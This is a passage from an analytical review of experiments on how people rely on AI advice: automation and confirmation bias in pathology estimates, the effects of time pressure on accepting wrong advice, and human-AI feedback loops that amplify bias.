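The experts were significantly more accurate overall with the AI, though practice may account for some of the improvement because everyone had the AI in the second round. The countdown made unaided estimates slightly worse, but its effect across both rounds could be due to chance. Experts' average confidence also rose with the AI, from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale.

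### Thirty-eight changes for the worse

To count changes of mind, Rosbach and colleagues classed an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true value, and wrong otherwise. They chose 25% because it is the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing.

In 67 of the 560 judgements with AI, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right judgement with a wrong one (a negative consultation). Negative consultations outnumbered corrections, but if the two were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

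Average accuracy improved even though more of these changes did harm than good, because accuracy depends on the size of the error, while harm and good depend on which side of the threshold the estimate falls. For example, if an image has 30% tumour cells, an expert who first estimates 45% and settles on 24% after the AI gives 20% has cut the error from 15 points to 6. The change still counts as a negative consultation because it crosses the threshold. Most of the 38 negative consultations were probably more serious than this, since their average error was 23.6 points.

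Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. They compare this with a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which found negative consultation rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields, and see the match as a sign that the bias is fairly stable across clinical settings.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. A negative consultation can happen only when the expert is right at first and the AI is wrong, but the 7% rate is calculated over all 560 judgements. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold in 20% of cases and the experts were right on their own in 80%. If their errors were independent, only about 90 of the 560 judgements could have led to a negative consultation, and the experts would have switched to the AI's wrong answer in 42% of those. A rate of 7% could therefore reflect a good AI with very trusting users or a poor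 AI with cautious ones. Also, most of the studies that Goddard and colleagues reviewed concerned yes-or-no decisions, often without images.

Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that wrong advice from clinical decision support raises the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%. If this is a relative increase, an error rate of 20% would rise to about 25%. Unlike the 7%, the 26% compares people who receive wrong advice with people who don't. It is much smaller than the increases of 30 to 60 percentage points that the National Academies committee reported, mostly from aviation.

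Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert whose estimates are typically off by 14 percentage points can easily estimate 30% one day and 20% two weeks later. If the AI's estimate is also below 25%, the expert appears to have followed it. The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without AI, which would have shown how often this happens.

### Near advice and far advice

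To look for confirmation bias, Rosbach and colleagues selected 216 cases in which the final estimate was more than five points out and in which the first estimate, the AI and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. They then compared the gap between the first estimate and the advice with the gap that remained between the final estimate and the advice. The slope was 0.61, so each extra 10 points in the first gap left about 6 more in the second. (The formula as printed measures the two gaps in opposite directions, which would normally make the slope negative, but the text describes it as here.)

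The researchers' interpretation is that experts stayed closer to the AI's wrong estimate when it was close to their own wrong estimate. That is true, but it does not require any preference for agreement. Someone who always gives the advice the same weight w will end up at

final estimate = (1 − w) × first estimate + w × advice

Subtracting the advice from both sides gives

final estimate − advice = (1 − w) × (first estimate − advice)

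The slope is therefore 1 − w. A person who always moves 39% of the way to the advice produces a slope of 0.61, whether the advice is 5 points away or 50. By this measure, someone who ignored the AI would show the strongest confirmation bias, with a slope of 1.

A supplementary analysis found a slope of 0.52 when the final estimate was within five points of the truth, compared with 0.64 for moderate errors and 0.49 for severe ones. The pattern therefore also appears when estimates are nearly correct, whereas it should be specific to mistakes if false confirmation were producing it.

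Rosbach and colleagues recognised that a fixed weight could explain the slope, so they did a second analysis. It covered cases where both the first and final estimates were off by more than five points, and separated advice within 15 points of the first estimate from advice farther away. If experts favour advice that confirms their view, they should give more weight to the closer advice.

| Weight in the final estimate | Near advice (78 cases) | Far advice (139 cases) |
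|---|---|---|
| Expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |

This is the right kind of comparison, and the difference is in the predicted direction. The researchers think it confirms their interpretation, but three calculations they did not make, based on their published figures, give reason for more caution.

First, the difference between the weights of 0.60 and 0.43 may be due to chance. When the advice is close to the expert's first estimate, it is hard to tell which of the two the expert followed, so the weights for near advice are imprecise. The standard errors are 0.17 for the 0.60 and 0.06 for the 0.43, which gives a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −0.2 to 0.5.

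The selection of cases could also have produced the difference. For near advice, the AI had to be wrong by more than five points and in the same direction as the expert. For far advice, it could be right. For example, an expert might first estimate 80% tumour cells in an image that has 50%, while the AI gives 50%. If the expert adopts the advice, the final estimate is right and the case is excluded from the analysis. If the expert stays at 80%, the case remains. This lowers the apparent weight of far advice. The selection can also raise the apparent weight of near advice, because experts who adopt the AI's error stay in the analysis, while those who resist it and land close to the truth drop out.

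Even without selection, the weights measure more than the AI's influence. The expert's second estimate will partly resemble the AI's because both depend on how many tumour cells are in the image. Suppose the true percentages vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the errors in the expert's two estimates and the AI's are independent and about as large as the experts' unaided errors. An expert who never looks at the AI's estimate will then appear to give it a weight of 0.41. If half of the expert's error recurs from one round to the next, as it might when an image is misleading, the apparent weight is still about 0.20.

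Across all 560 judgements, Rosbach and colleagues found a weight of 0.44 on the AI's estimate and 0.55 on the expert's own, and took 0.44 as the size of the anchoring effect. The AI probably had some real influence, since errors fell when it was available. But experts' second estimates would be related to the AI's even if they had ignored it, so without a group that repeated the task unaided, there is no way to tell how much of the 0.44 is due to that influence. The same problem affects the study's finding that even poor advice had a weight of 0.30.

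Giving more weight to advice that is close to one's own estimate is not necessarily a mistake. This AI was very accurate on some images and badly wrong on others. An AI estimate 40 points away from an experienced pathologist's is more likely to be badly wrong, so it deserves less weight.

The experts were also more confident when the AI's estimate was near theirs (3.87 out of 5) than when it was far away (3.24). This fits false confirmation, because all the near cases in this comparison were shared mistakes. But agreement should usually raise confidence, and the experts could not know that it was misleading in these cases. The images may also have differed, so the experts might have felt surer about the near cases even before they saw the AI's estimate.

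### Ten seconds per image

The researchers expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias, since people in a hurry may fall back on what they already believe. Their measures moved in different directions:

| With the AI's estimate | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
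| Negative consultations, out of 280 | 19 | 19 |
| Average error in those cases, in points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Slope between the two gaps | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The increase in reliance is statistically significant. (The earlier papers give 0.49 and 0.55.) Rosbach and colleagues concluded from the lower slope that time pressure had weakened confirmation bias. They suggest that automation bias may replace it when people are short of time, so that people accept the AI's estimate whether or not it agrees with their own.

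The lower slope may have a simpler explanation. If the slope is 1 − w, a fall from 0.65 to 0.56 means that the weight on the advice rose from 0.35 to 0.44, which is close to the changes in the first two rows of the table. The lower slope and the higher reliance would then be the same result measured in two ways, and neither shows that people became less inclined to favour advice that agreed with them. To test that, the researchers would have to compare near and far advice separately with and without the countdown. With only 78 near cases in all, they would have little chance of detecting a difference.

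The fall in the slope could also be due to chance. The standard errors are 0.04 and 0.05, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 0.21 to a rise of about 0.03.

Greater reliance on the AI is the most natural explanation for what remains, but the countdown's effect on the first estimates could also contribute. The countdown applied in the first round too, apparently to the same images, and made those estimates less accurate. An expert's second estimate, given two weeks later, will tend to lie farther from a hurried first estimate than from an unhurried one. In the example of the expert who never looks at the AI, making the first estimates as inaccurate as they were under the countdown raises the apparent weight on the AI from 0.41 to 0.45, which is more than half of the increase in the table.

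The reliance measure has a similar weakness. It divides the distance between an expert's first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the advice. Unlike the weight of advice, it ignores direction. An expert who first says 40%, sees advice of 60% and then says 30% has moved away from the AI but still scores 0.25. Anything that makes estimates less consistent can therefore look like reliance. This may also affect the finding that more experienced participants relied on the AI less. The measure fell by 0.06 for each step up the four experience bands, which could mean that experienced pathologists trust themselves more or that their estimates vary less.

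The negative consultations provide little evidence about time pressure. There were only 19 in each condition, so the countdown could have nearly doubled or nearly halved their frequency without this experiment detecting the change. Rosbach and colleagues accept that they may have had too few to find an effect. They emphasize severity more, because the average error in these cases rose by 8.4 points and reliance rose from 0.58 to 0.65. But the errors varied so much from case to case that, if the cases are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in error runs from about −4 to 21 points.

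On average, relying more on the AI under time pressure would not have been a mistake here. Experts were 3.1 points more accurate with the AI than without it when they had a countdown, and 1.8 points more accurate when they had none. The difference between these gains could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that experts under time pressure should have relied on the AI less. When the AI shared an expert's mistake, relying on it more or less would have made little difference, because the expert's own first estimate was wrong in the same direction.

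A follow-up could settle much of this with two changes. One group would judge the images twice without AI, to show how much estimates change without advice. The other participants would receive advice randomly set either near their first estimate or far from it, with and without a countdown, and the analysis would include every case. The countdown itself is harder to fix. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists at work are short of time because they have many specimens to examine, and they can spend longer on one by hurrying over another.

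## Other experiments that limit the time to decide

In the pathology experiment, a countdown raised the experts' measured reliance on the AI, but it remained unclear whether time pressure leads people to accept more wrong advice. Other researchers have limited the time people had to check baggage X-rays, compare pairs of faces or solve logic puzzles. Their experiments examine whether people under time pressure rely more on an AI adviser, whether they accept more of its wrong advice, and whether the person and the AI together make more errors.

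These questions can have different answers. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the AI is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements and the person in 8. A person who settles the disagreements by tossing a coin accepts 4 pieces of wrong advice, and the team makes 15 errors. If haste makes the same person follow the AI in 70% of them, they rely on it more and accept between 5 and 6 pieces of wrong advice, but the team makes only 13 errors. The example leaves out that haste usually makes the person's own judgement worse as well.

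### When haste helped

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid. They varied how reliable the aid was and how much time people had. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when the aid was unreliable.

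*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) summarizes another 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller, in which time pressure helped people by making them less likely to overrule good advice. People with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid's recommendations, and they did worse than the aid alone. People in a hurry followed the recommendations and did as well as the aid or better.

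The 2013 study found that this benefit was smaller when the targets were easy to find, probably because a hurried person can still spot an easy target and gains little by deferring to the aid.

Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could stop people from neglecting highly reliable aids. The habit of complying may also last. In *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2010), 72 students used a 95% reliable aid for two sessions. Those who had to hurry in the first session kept complying with the aid in the second, even when they had time to overrule it, and performed just as well. But a person who has learned to comply would have trouble noticing if the aid later became less reliable.

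### Searching bags and scans

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found no such increase in dependence. Their 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-rays of bags, with either 5 or 10 seconds per image. They saw only a small window of the image at a time and moved it with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each bag the novices searched. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time first indicated whether the bag contained a weapon.

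Participants with 10 seconds were right in 90.4% of trials, and those with 5 seconds in 83.7%. The aid did not significantly change this gap. When a bag was harmless, people searched less of it if they had less time or had the aid, but the two effects did not reinforce each other.

People had little to gain from depending on this aid. With 10 seconds, they were more accurate than the aid, and with 5 seconds they were only slightly less accurate. The researchers make a similar point, and add that the earlier experiments by Rice's group used much stronger time pressure. The researchers also counted an answer as "no weapon" if someone ran out of time. Some weapons may therefore have been counted as missed only because the person was slow to answer, which may have exaggerated the harm from haste.

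Time pressure can make people rely more on their own expectations without making them follow the machine. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in one quarter of the image. People with 5 seconds were 4.8 percentage points better at detecting weapons there than elsewhere, while people with 10 seconds did equally well in both areas.

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey used the same mouse technique in two experiments in which people searched a simulated medical image for target letters. Time pressure made people perform worse when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They again searched less under time pressure and when they had the aid, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that people followed the aid without checking thoroughly. But people with the aid always did worse than the aid alone,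 so they must still have overruled some of its correct answers.

The timing of the advice may matter too. Two other baggage-screening experiments, with limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds, differed in whether people saw the aid's advice before or after inspecting the X-ray. Time pressure reduced accuracy with or without an aid when the advice came first, but harmed only the people without an aid when it came afterwards. It did not improve performance in either experiment. Advice that comes after a hurried inspection can make up for what the person missed, while advice that comes first may shorten the inspection. But these were separate experiments, so something other than the order could explain the difference.

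All of these tasks involve finding something in a picture, but Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) studied planning in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Participants matched missiles to missions and could call on automation, and the researchers tightened the time requirements towards the end. People then used the automation significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not clearly change. This is a kind of reliance, but it does not show that people examined the resulting plan less carefully. Since the pressure always came late, practice or tiredness may also have contributed.

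### Faces that disappear

Passport officers reportedly have targets of 40 to 70 seconds per traveller, and they increasingly use facial recognition systems. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 online participants in the United States whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer in their own time, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, and gave a final answer without seeing the photographs again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

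Each person judged 26 pairs at each of the three limits. People who choose their own pace usually take 5 or 6 seconds per pair, so only the 2-second limit was really short. (The first row below is a calculation from the published averages.)

| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answer right | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Answers changed after advice | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
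| Fall in accuracy after wrong advice, as a share of first-answer accuracy | 44% | 45% | 31% |

The system helped at every time limit, and significantly more at 2 seconds than at 10. It offset most of the harm from haste, reducing a gap of about 5 points between the first answers to about 2 points between the final ones.

People also changed their answers more often at 2 seconds, which Hua and colleagues interpret as greater reliance. They point out that some of this increase is automatic, because hurried people make more mistakes and so disagree more often with an accurate system, which gives them more chances to switch. The published figures suggest that people switched in roughly 45% of disagreements at 10 seconds and 50% at 2 seconds. If so, they were only slightly more willing to defer when hurried.

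Participants should have deferred to the system much more often. When they disagreed with it, the system was right about nine times in ten. Someone who always followed it would have scored 92.3%, far above the 78% to 80% that participants reached with its help. Participants switched to the system's answer in about half of the disagreements where it was right and about two-fifths of those where it was wrong, so they chose when to switch only slightly better than chance.

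When the advice was correct, people switched in 30% of trials where they had marked their first answer as a guess, but in only 7% of those where they were "definitely" sure of it. This is broadly sensible, because the surer people were, the more often they were right. But first answers that people were "definitely" sure of were right only 74% of the time, so they had little reason to overrule a system that was right 92.3% of the time.

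Hua and colleagues expected haste to make people accept more of the system's errors, but did not find a significant increase (p = 0.29). This is weak evidence that haste makes no difference, because the system made only two errors in each set of 26 pairs. The statistical test also compared the accuracy people lost after wrong advice in percentage points, and people with 2 seconds had fewer right answers to lose. As a share of those answers, the loss was larger at 2 seconds than at 10, as the last row of the table shows. The researchers say that a longer test with more errors is needed.

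In an earlier experiment with easier pairs of faces, their results went in the expected direction but were not significant, despite a large sample. They suspect the system had little room to help because participants did so well alone. That is plausible, and they registered the second experiment's design in advance, but the effect of haste on reliance has appeared clearly in only one of the two experiments.

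Because the faces disappeared, the experiment also cannot show whether haste stops people from looking for contrary evidence. A passport officer who disagrees with the system can look at the traveller again, but these participants had only their memory of the faces. The result shows how people weigh a fading impression against advice.

### An AI described as 85% accurate

In the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. They saw facts such as study hours, absences and past failures at the same time as an AI's prediction. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, and chose 15 training cases on which it was that accurate. The AI was right in only 58.3% of the 36 test cases, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its correct predictions to see whether participants would notice.

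Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case and could not move on early. They rejected the reversed predictions, which were wrong, 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% with 25. On the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time whatever the limit.

Rastogi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring. On their account, people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it, but adjusting takes effort and time, so a hurried person stops too soon. Collins replies that following an AI is not a bias if you have good reason to think it is 85% accurate. He also points out that the researchers could observe only disagreement. It might reflect gradual adjustment, but people might equally defer by default and switch only when they see a clear reason.

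The best use of the information that people had gives a way to judge this dispute. Suppose passing and failing are equally likely, and the AI's errors are independent of the person's. Someone who believes that the AI is right 85% of the time should overrule it only if their own evidence favours the other answer by more than

0.85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 5.7 to 1

Ten seconds may be too short to find evidence that strong in a list of facts, while 25 seconds may sometimes be enough. A sensible person would therefore reject more wrong advice when given more time. Rastogi and colleagues found this pattern, but it fits both anchoring and sensible weighing of the evidence. To show anchoring, they would need to measure how strongly the facts alone persuaded people at each time limit, and find that people stayed with the AI even when their own evidence against it was stronger than 5.7 to 1.

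Their second experiment, with 479 people, supports Collins more directly. The AI was 60% accurate on the test cases, but participants were again told that it was 85% accurate and saw training cases consistent with that figure. People working without the AI were right 61.9% of the time, so participants should have followed it nearly always, given what they had been told and shown. By that standard they relied on it too little, following its confident predictions in about 84% to 88% of cases and rejecting more than a third of the wrong predictions it was less confident about.

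Collins is therefore right that these experiments do not establish a bias. But they show that people may accept wrong advice more often when short of time, and whatever the reason, that matters to anyone affected by the decision. Rastogi and colleagues defend the gap between stated and actual accuracy as realistic, since a system can perform worse on new cases than on those used to develop it. If that happens, telling people about anchoring will not help much. They need an up-to-date accuracy figure or feedback that shows the decline.

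The evidence about time also has limits. Each extra second raised rejection of the reversed predictions by about one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. Collins notes that the interval barely excludes zero, that the researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and that the data are not public. He also suspects a mistake in the chart showing 10% disagreement on the other cases, because that figure seems too low.

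### Rushing the first look or the final decision

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) asked people to answer before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. They limited either the time to examine the problem before the first answer or the time to consider the suggestion before the final one. The tasks involved spatial reasoning and estimating the number of objects.

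Shortening the first look had different effects in different tasks, but people tended to follow the AI less when they had less time for the final decision. Researchers using advice-first tasks usually expected the opposite. People also generally kept their first answers.

A simple explanation is that people in a hurry are more likely to keep whichever answer came first. That is the AI's answer if they saw it before forming their own, and their own if they had already committed to one. The face-matching result also fits this explanation, because the time limit applied only to the first look. It made people's first answers worse, but they could then take as long as they liked to reconsider.

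Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) compared the two orders in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Online participants played doctors treating aliens, using each alien's symptoms and a set of logical rules to choose a medicine. The best medicine scored 1 and a less effective one scored 0.5. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its average score was 0.70. It also gave a reason that participants could check against the rules.

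In the main experiment, 316 people worked through as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes. Half of the conditions had on-screen timers, including one with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

| | Average score, no timer | Average score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Flawed advice accepted, no timer | Flawed advice accepted, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
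| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

This experiment gives the clearest evidence that time pressure can increase acceptance of poor advice. The timer significantly raised acceptance of flawed recommendations, by 18 percentage points, when the advice came first. When people answered first, the increase was 8 points, which the researchers describe as marginal.

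Yet the team's score fell by only 0.03 in both orders, compared with 0.15 for people without AI. Since 40% of recommendations were flawed, an 18-point rise in how often people accepted them means about 7 more flawed recommendations accepted per 100 puzzles (0.4 × 18). Half of the flawed recommendations were for medicines that still earned half a point, and hurried people would have got many of those puzzles wrong anyway.

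In an earlier version of the experiment, with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes. When advice came first, acceptance of flawed advice rose only from 51% to 56% with the timer on, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers noticed that once people had worked with the timer, they kept up the faster pace without it. The students in Rice's 2010 experiment also kept complying with the aid after the time pressure ended. An experiment that compares the same people with and without time pressure may therefore underestimate its effect.

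### Spending time on the doubtful cases

Rastogi and colleagues propose a rule for dividing limited time among decisions to prevent the most errors. When the AI is confident, the person gets the shortest time that still allows some oversight, and the remaining time goes to cases where the AI is unsure. They prove that this is the best way to divide a fixed amount of time between the two groups of cases, provided that extra time never reduces accuracy when the AI is unsure and never increases it when the AI is confident. The second condition could hold because a person who keeps looking for reasons to doubt a good answer may eventually reject it.

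In the second experiment, the AI was less than 75% confident in half of the 40 test cases. Some participants had 25 seconds for each of those cases and 10 seconds for each of the rest, an average of 17.5 seconds. Others had constant or randomly assigned limits with about the same average.

The rule made little difference to accuracy. People whose time followed the AI's confidence were right in 61.0% of cases, compared with 61.5% for people with constant limits and 61.1% for people with random ones. They also accepted fewer of the AI's confident predictions, 84% instead of about 88%. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people noticed they had more time whenever the advice seemed doubtful, and concluded that the AI was worse than it was.

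Another group had the same time limits and also saw a label showing whether the AI's confidence was low or high. When the AI was unsure and wrong, this group was right in 43.8% of cases, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with AI. Its overall accuracy was 61.9%, the same as that of people working alone and not significantly better than that of the other groups. The label may have helped more than the extra time, but the experiment cannot separate their effects because nobody saw the label with a constant time limit. Collins observes that whatever made people reject more wrong advice also made them reject more right advice, so the groups had similar accuracy.

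When the AI was unsure and wrong, people working alone got 61.8% of cases right, far more than any group with AI. They had 25 seconds for every case, but the groups with AI that got more time for doubtful cases also had 25 seconds for these. If an AI is no more accurate than its user, hiding its least confident predictions might help more than giving people longer to think about them, although the experiment did not test this.

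Swaroop and colleagues suggest changing whether people see advice before or after giving their own answer, as well as how much time they have. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first took 41 seconds per puzzle and those who answered first took 55, with similar accuracy. At those speeds, a person would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with advice first and about 22 when answering first. With advice first, they would earn about 22 points instead of 17 but lose about 8 to mistakes instead of 5. Seeing the advice first is therefore better unless losing a point does more than about twice as much harm as earning one does good. In an emergency department, where a wrong treatment can be much worse than a delayed one, answering first could easily be better.

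Whether advice should come before or after a person's own answer may also depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two groups by how often they accepted flawed advice, then compared them in a condition that mixed puzzles with advice first, advice second and no advice. Under time pressure, the group that accepted flawed advice more often scored 55% on hard puzzles when advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. On easy puzzles, the order made little difference to their accuracy, and they were faster with advice first. The other group did about as well on hard puzzles with either order and was faster with advice first.

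A system could in principle learn from a person's early decisions which order suits them. Each person's acceptance of flawed advice was fairly stable, and the researchers could predict it in the second half of a session from the first half. Personality questionnaires predicted it poorly. But this was an exploratory analysis of small groups, and nobody in the experiment used a system that adapted to them. At work, such a system would also need cases with known answers to find out who accepts bad advice, and a way to tell which new cases are hard.

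### Why the answers differ

The table brings together the three questions for the main experiments. A dash marks a gap in the headline results.

| Study | Task | Time | AI accuracy | More reliance in a hurry? | More wrong advice accepted? | Team worse than with more time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | Drone targets | Short or longer | High or low | Yes | – | Better with a reliable aid, worse with an unreliable one |
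| Rieger and colleagues | Weapons in bags | 5 or 10 s | 85% | No sign | – | Yes |
| Rieger and Manzey | Letters in a medical image | Short or longer | High | Less searching | – | No |
| Boussemart and colleagues | Missile planning | Tighter late in the mission | – | More calls for help | – | – |
| Hua and colleagues | Matching faces | 2, 5 or 10 s | 92.3% | Yes, slightly | No significant rise | Slightly |
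| Rastogi and colleagues, first experiment | Student results | 10 to 25 s | 58.3%, described as 85% | Only on reversed predictions | Yes | – |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | Logic puzzles | Timer or none | Score of 0.70 | Measured on flawed advice only | Yes | Slightly |
| Swaroop and colleagues, own answer first | Logic puzzles | Timer or none | Score of 0.70 | Measured on flawed advice only | Marginal rise | Slightly |
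| Cao and colleagues | Spatial reasoning and counting | Short first look or final decision | – | Less when the final decision was rushed | – | – |

Researchers sometimes treat the first question as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring reliance, cites "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. This claim is the basis for a test of the paper's own measure, in which 20 people have one hour to build web applications and another 20 have four, all using any AI tools they like. If the measure is valid, the argument goes, it should be higher in the one-hour group. This prediction is reasonable, but a higher score would not be independent evidence that time pressure increases reliance, because the test assumes it does. The baggage-screening and final-decision results also show that the effect depends on the task.

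Much of the variation makes sense when we compare the AI's accuracy with that of a hurried person. Someone who is right 63% of the time after a 2-second look clearly benefits from following a 92% accurate system. A baggage screener who is right almost 85% of the time even in a hurry gains little from following an 85% accurate aid. Time pressure helps most when it stops people from overruling a much better adviser, and harms most when it stops them from using knowledge that the adviser lacks. The type of explanation may also matter. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that when people tried to spot fake reviews, the effects of time limits and financial pressure depended on which explanation they saw.

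The experiments also limit different parts of the decision. In the logic puzzles, the rules and symptoms stayed on the screen, so people could check the advice, and those who accepted bad advice either did not check it or checked it badly. In the face-matching task, nobody could check anything after the advice appeared. A rise in reliance may therefore reflect a shortened check in the puzzles and a weaker first impression in the face-matching task.

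The question about wrong advice is the hardest to answer because good AI systems make few errors. With an AI that is 92.3% accurate, researchers would need about 260 cases per time limit, ten times as many as Hua and colleagues used, to show each person 20 errors at each limit. Researchers can get more errors by using a less accurate AI. Rastogi and colleagues' AI was wrong in 42% of cases and Swaroop and colleagues' gave flawed advice in 40%, so both could measure how people respond to bad advice. But, as with the flight simulators, people may treat an adviser that errs so often differently from one that rarely does. The clear rise in acceptance of wrong advice therefore comes from the experiments least like work with a highly accurate system. Only one experiment came close to such work, and it had too few errors to give a clear answer.

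## Experiments on repeated use and bias that builds up

Someone who works with an AI adviser every day may see thousands of its answers. In two of the experiments on time pressure, habits that people formed under pressure continued after it ended. Repeated use might also change how people judge a case before they see any advice. If so, an AI's bias could affect decisions that people make without consulting it, and asking them to judge first would not prevent this.

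### How a small lean can grow

A bias can pass from people to an AI and back again. When developers train an AI on people's slightly biased judgements, the AI learns the bias and may exaggerate it. People who use the AI see its answers repeatedly, and their own judgements move towards those of the AI. If people's judgements later become training data, the cycle repeats.

The exaggeration comes from how such systems learn. Suppose people are shown 100 pictures of groups of faces. The average expression is sad in 50 of them and happy in the other 50. People classify 70 correctly, 35 sad and 35 happy. The other 30 are hard to tell, and people call 18 of them sad and 12 happy, with no pattern that an AI could learn. In total, people call 53 pictures sad, 3 too many. An AI that learns to match people's answers as often as possible will call all 30 hard pictures sad, because "sad" is the more likely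 answer for each. It calls 65 pictures sad in total, 15 too many.

If someone uses this AI and adopts its answer on half of the hard pictures they would have called happy, they call 59 pictures sad instead of 53. Retraining the AI on their answers changes nothing, because it already calls every hard picture sad. In this example, the number of pictures people call sad can rise to 65, but no further unless the bias spreads to the clear pictures. A feedback loop can therefore make a bias several times larger without making it grow forever.

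### Faces, dots and financial managers

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested most of this cycle. In their main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but people called 53% of all the sets sad. Earlier research had found that people tend to read ambiguous expressions as negative when they see them only briefly, so the short viewing time may have caused the bias that started the cycle.

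The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these people's 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad. To find out why, they retrained it on other labels. When the labels were almost perfectly correct but leaned 3 points towards "sad", the network's answers also leaned by 3 points. It classified every set as sad when the labels were random with the same lean. As in the example of the 30 hard pictures, the network exaggerated the lean most when it had little else to learn from.

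Another 50 people then judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them sad. For the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Over six blocks of these trials, the share of their first answers that were "sad" rose from 51% to 61%. They gave each first answer before seeing the network's answer for that set, so the rise came from learning the network's bias toward "sad" on earlier sets.

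To see whether people would have the same effect on each other, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with 50 people who had studied the original participants' answers. These people called 55% of new sets sad, not significantly more than the people they had learned from did. Two other groups received false information about whose answers they were seeing.

| Whose answers people saw | Whose answers they thought they saw | First answers of "sad", first to last block | Switched when the partner disagreed |
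|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | A person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
| People | A person | 51.5% on average, no clear trend | 11% |

People became most biased when they knew that they were dealing with an AI, and they switched answers two to three times as often when they believed that an AI disagreed with them. The network's stronger bias also contributed, as comparing the first two rows with the last two shows.

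The network classified 66% of sets correctly, against 63% for the people whose answers had trained it. Someone who treated it as a slightly better judge was right, but also picked up its bias.

Two other experiments tested only the second half of the cycle, in which an AI changes people. In one, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving right, and a biased algorithm then gave figures about 25 points too high on average. People's own estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7. Another 50 people used only the biased algorithm for longer. Their bias grew by about a point per block, and their estimates averaged 5 points higher than before, a fifth of the algorithm's error.

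The other experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men, although men of all races hold 44% of such jobs in the United States. Fifty people looked at these images for 1.5 seconds at a time. Before and after, they picked who was most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and genders. They chose White men 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% afterward. Among 50 people who looked at abstract patterns instead, the rate hardly changed (28% to 27%).

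Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but their experiments ran the cycle only once. They did not train a second network on the judgements of people whom the first had biased, so it is unknown whether the bias would have kept growing. It is also unknown how long the change lasts, because they measured judgements only during or soon after contact with the AI. They did not vary how much time people had, so the results cannot show whether time pressure speeds up the learning.

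### A bias passed on in hiring

An AI can also make people biased in a task where they showed no bias before. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. The researchers controlled the quality of the résumés and used names and affinity groups to suggest that candidates were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

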